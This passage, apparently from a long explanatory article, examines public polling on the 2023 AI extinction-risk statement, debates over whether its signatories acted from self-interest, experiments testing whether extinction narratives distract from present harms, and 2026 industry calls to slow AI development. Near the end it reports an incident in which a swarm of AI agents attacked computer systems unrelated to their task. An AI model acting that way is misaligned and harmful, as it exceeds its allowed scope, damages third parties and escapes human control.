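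The questions, however, gave extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, and a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. The researchers also did not have to say what governments should do about the danger. Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, and the same people might now answer quite differently.

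### Polls that reused the wording

Within days of the statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled the American public on the sentence itself. It surveyed 2,407 adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023 and adjusted the results for age, education, party and other characteristics to represent the whole adult population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58 percent were in favour and 22 percent against. Most people in every age group supported the statement, though disagreement was highest among those aged 18 to 24.

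YouGov put the wording to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules for AI, and 70 percent agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed. The students' youth may explain some of the gap, given the age pattern Rethink Priorities found, but undergraduates at one university are not representative of young people in general.

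Agreement did not mean that people were anxious. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68 percent of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives, which was nearly unchanged from April. It also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Measure | Estimated answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | About 1 percent |
| Median (half of adults gave less, half more) | 15 percent |
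| Mean | 26 percent |
| Share of adults who gave exactly zero | 13 percent |

The mean is so high because a minority gave very large numbers. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered a scale of answers in words rather than numbers, an estimated 66 percent called extinction "not at all likely". Worry barely changed over the same weeks, so the form of the question probably explains most of the difference. Many people seem not to have had a settled estimate before the pollsters asked for one.

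Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and analysed the reasons of the 31.2 percent who disagreed. Some gave more than one:

- 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change, which the statement leaves out.
- 23.4 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of these expected it to do other harm.
- 21.6 percent thought that AI was not a threat yet. One said that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably.
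- 8.8 percent thought that people would keep AI under control, and the same share pointed to its benefits.

Many in the first group objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one of them wrote. Like the headline writers, they had read "alongside" as a claim of equal danger. Some might have agreed with a sentence that stopped at "a global priority", so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of opposition to action on AI.

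Agreement is just as hard to interpret. People who agree have shown that they don't find the idea absurd, which matters to a campaign against a taboo. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, and they didn't have to choose between AI and other uses of public money. Rethink Priorities pointed out that agreeing also didn't commit them to any particular policy. Asking people to divide a fixed budget among AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons would reveal more about their priorities.

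The low level of worry is a problem for anyone who hopes the statement will mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating the risks of AI, argues that talking to people directly about extinction won't build the movement needed to win stronger policies. Rethink Priorities found another obstacle. Many of its respondents said they weren't worried because AI can't cause extinction today. It suggested that campaigners explain why preparations have to begin long before the danger arrives.

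## Whether it served its signatories or distracted from present harms

Within days of the statement's release, critics accused the company heads who had signed it of serving their own interests. Many of the same critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a warning can distract people even if the signatories are sincere, and their self-interest wouldn't make the warning wrong.

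### The charge of self-interest

Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic three days after the release, argued that a company head who warns of extinction from AI also tells investors that the product has a great future. The warning assumes that AI will become enormously powerful. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Wong that such talk "makes the product seem more powerful". Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had made much the same argument about Altman in March, two months before the statement.

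Critics also suspected that the companies wanted to write their own rules. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times, which reported his remarks, noted that Facebook had once asked for regulation and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote it. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

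Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms, can happen even when the rules look strict, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Wong that the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would hollow out the agency.

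The company heads gave up nothing by signing, because the statement did not commit them to any action. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that opposes mass surveillance, saw "really sophisticated PR" from a company racing to build the technology it warned about. Bender asked why people who thought AI was so dangerous were still building it.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a less commercial explanation in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They traced the drive to build human-level AI to a group of utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argued that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability. Under their account, company heads could both believe their own warnings and benefit from them.

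### What Altman asked for in May 2023

In the two weeks before the statement, Altman said things that the critics could use. At the Senate hearing on 16 May, he proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. Days later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's AI Act turned out too strict. After a backlash, he tweeted that the company had "no plans to leave", as Wong recounted. Bender concluded that "actual, sensible regulation" was threatening OpenAI's business model.

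Altman was in an awkward position because he welcomed a law that did not yet exist while resisting one that legislators had nearly finished. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the two laws dealt with different things. Licenses for the most powerful models are aimed at extreme dangers, whereas the EU's draft would also have put duties on models already on the market. OpenAI's proposal for an international body, published on 22 May, would have let companies and open-source projects build models below a set level of capability without licenses or audits. That exemption would have protected most start-ups, but not a rival trying to catch up with OpenAI.

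### What a motive shows about a signature

Many of the signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had just given up a job at Google. Soroush Pour, a technologist who published a reply to the critics on 1 June, wrote that some company figures had worried about AI long before they had a product. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had discussed the danger in his doctoral dissertation, and Altman had written about it before OpenAI existed, as even Wong noted. Pour found it hard to imagine a chief executive promoting a company by saying that its product could wipe out humanity. That is a fair point about customers but a weaker one about investors, who may care more about how powerful the technology will be.

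Meta's absence is harder to interpret. Its leaders gave up any advertising or lobbying benefit from signing, but staying off the list suited Meta's interests about as well as signing suited OpenAI's. Meta had begun to release models that outsiders could download and modify, and licensing would have threatened that approach.

A signature is weaker evidence of belief when the signer had another motive to sign. Suppose 90 percent of company heads who fear extinction would sign, and 60 percent of those who don't fear it would also sign, for the publicity. Someone who began with a 50 percent estimate that a particular company head was worried should raise it only to 60 percent on seeing the signature. Now suppose half of worried professors would sign, but only 5 percent of unworried ones, who have little to gain. For a professor, the same 50 percent estimate should rise to about 91 percent. The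 numbers are invented, but they show why the professors' signatures are better evidence of belief, even though the company heads' signatures drew the headlines.

The signatories' motive doesn't show whether their belief is true. A roofer who reports a leak will earn money from the repair, but the only way to know if there is a leak is to check the roof. Wong's article doesn't make a similar check for AI. It calls the apocalypse "science fiction" and argues that programs such as GPT-4 had improved only incrementally, but that claim about the technology would need defending even if every signatory had nothing to gain.

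### The company heads in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the three company heads had a chance to support binding regulation when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules, and Google also objected. Amodei asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

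In 2023 Altman had proposed something close to requiring government approval before companies released AI models, but in May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that such a requirement would be "disastrous". Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and in September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian transparency law. OpenAI did not endorse it. Hassabis kept calling for international bodies to oversee AI, which put little pressure on his own company because no single company could set one up.

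All three companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused. Signing was a marked change for OpenAI, which had earlier threatened to leave Europe, but the Act was already law, and companies had to obey it whether or not they signed the code.

### The calls for slower development in 2026

The company heads began asking for limits on their own work in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI wanted help to slow down. Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

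Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. This would explain why he signed the statement but not the pause letter, though he gave the reason three years later.

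On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed the essay with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators within the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described two stricter parts of the plan. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a model's training or release.

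The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks of such calls had produced no new laws.

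### David Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb its fixed costs and smaller companies could not. He had made a similar complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Sacks expected a fixed threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, which is plausible if computing power keeps getting cheaper.

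His argument about fixed costs is sound for audits and paperwork but applies less well to the wait between models, which would mostly slow the leading companies. VandeHei and Allen also report safety advocates' usual answer, that small models can be dangerous because anyone who downloads one can modify it. But Sacks also doubts the danger itself. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability to discipline the companies than make them seek approval. According to the headline, he wanted them to slow down and "stop asking for anything in return".

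A slowdown that binds everyone can also help whoever is ahead, since the others get no chance to overtake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Amodei himself presented it as a benefit that labs could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

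Slowing down when rivals do not is a better test of a company's sincerity, because the company may lose ground. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that is his own assessment.

| Conduct | What it fits best | Why |
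|---|---|---|
| Altman wrote about extinction before founding OpenAI | Sincerity | He had no AI company to promote |
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement | Both | It cost nothing and brought publicity |
| Altman threatened to leave the EU | Self-interest | The law would have applied to OpenAI's existing products |
| Altman rejected government approval of models in 2025 | Self-interest | He reversed his position as OpenAI's commercial stakes grew |
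| Amodei gave SB 1047 qualified support | Sincerity, mostly | It would have bound Anthropic, though a reputation for caution also attracts staff and customers |
| Anthropic delayed training by six weeks | Sincerity, mostly | It gave up time in a race, though not much |
| All three called for limits on the whole industry in 2026 | Both | Limits would reduce the danger and could protect the leaders' position |

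Altman's record is the most mixed of the three, and Amodei's is the most consistent with sincere belief. But a sincere person can favor rules that happen to suit his company, so the case for Amodei's plan has to rest on what the rules would do.

### The distraction argument

Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still far off. If so, they argued, the harms AI was already causing deserved more weight, and people could start reducing them at once. They expected AI to worsen inequality and to help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies restrict people's freedom. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with present AI. They accepted that extreme risks belonged in the conversation but did not want them to dominate it.

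The present harms that critics had in mind were well documented. Wong listed facial recognition that works badly on some races, biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting software, scams and fake pornography. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told him that the "sci-fi narrative" drew attention away from problems people could start working on immediately. Wong added that existing harms are easier to ignore because they mostly affect marginalised people, while the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too. In TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, compared the focus on extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry.

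Bender's objection goes further than saying the danger is distant. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a marketing term, coined for a grant proposal in the 1950s, and now lumps together chess programs, protein models and chatbots. If she is right, no single technology is advancing towards superintelligence, and time spent on the extinction scenario is wasted whenever it is spent. Lazar and colleagues, by contrast, could change their minds if AI advanced fast enough.

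Hendrycks answered the charge on Twitter on the day of the release. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or", and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Pour went further in his reply to Lazar and colleagues, arguing that extinction matters more than inequality or concentrated power because society can recover from those but never from extinction. He also thought the danger urgent, because it might arrive within a few decades and would be extremely hard to deal with.

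Pour's point about permanence explains why extinction would be worse, but not how likely it is. Hendrycks's answer is convincing about concern, since a person can worry about two things at once. It is less convincing about money and time, because a grant spent on one project can't pay for another. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) put present harms first partly because researchers had limited resources.

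Whether work on extinction risk takes attention from work on present harms depends on whether total attention is fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that attention to extinction could draw people to the dangers of AI in general. If the share of attention going to present harms falls from 50 to 30 percent while the total doubles, present harms get a fifth more attention. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with work on extinction, cited a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that work on present harms gained attention and resources after the open letters of that spring. Much else changed in those months, including the spread of ChatGPT, so the letters may not have caused the increase.

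### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The largest direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

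The main groups read five headlines with short introductions, which warned of existential risks, described immediate harms or praised AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so the writing would not differ between groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also rated how likely and serious those outcomes were.

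The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed compared with the control group. The P-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually accept an effect as real only if the adjusted value is below 0.05.

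| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

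Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Similarly, many Americans who disagreed with the statement in polls had put other problems first. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Hendrycks had used almost the same words.

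The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But Raji and Whittaker were worried about which problems people would work on and regulators would try to solve, and Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not funding or lawmaking. Participants could give every danger a high rating without having to choose among them, as a legislature must when it decides which bill to debate first. The experiments also can't show what years of coverage might do, because participants read only five headlines in one sitting.

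### How remote the danger looks in late 2026

Lazar and colleagues' argument depended partly on runaway AI being remote. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, but AI has since become far more capable. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but the incident is hard to classify as either a present harm or a future one, because it was both a real cyberattack and a small example of the loss of control that many signatories feared.

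Faster progress weakens the claim that extinction is too distant to plan for, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely, and biased software and fake pornography still harm people. Narayanan, one of Lazar's two co-authors, now expects AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but has doubts about how quickly they will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) share that expectation and call AI transformative. They take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading AI agents.

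They expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which would limit how fast AI changes society, however capable it is. They therefore disagree both with company heads who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with critics who see slower development as the main protection. They would put more effort into making society resilient, the defence they consider most neglected. In 2023, Narayanan and his co-authors likewise called for institutions that could deal with existing harms and prepare for new ones.
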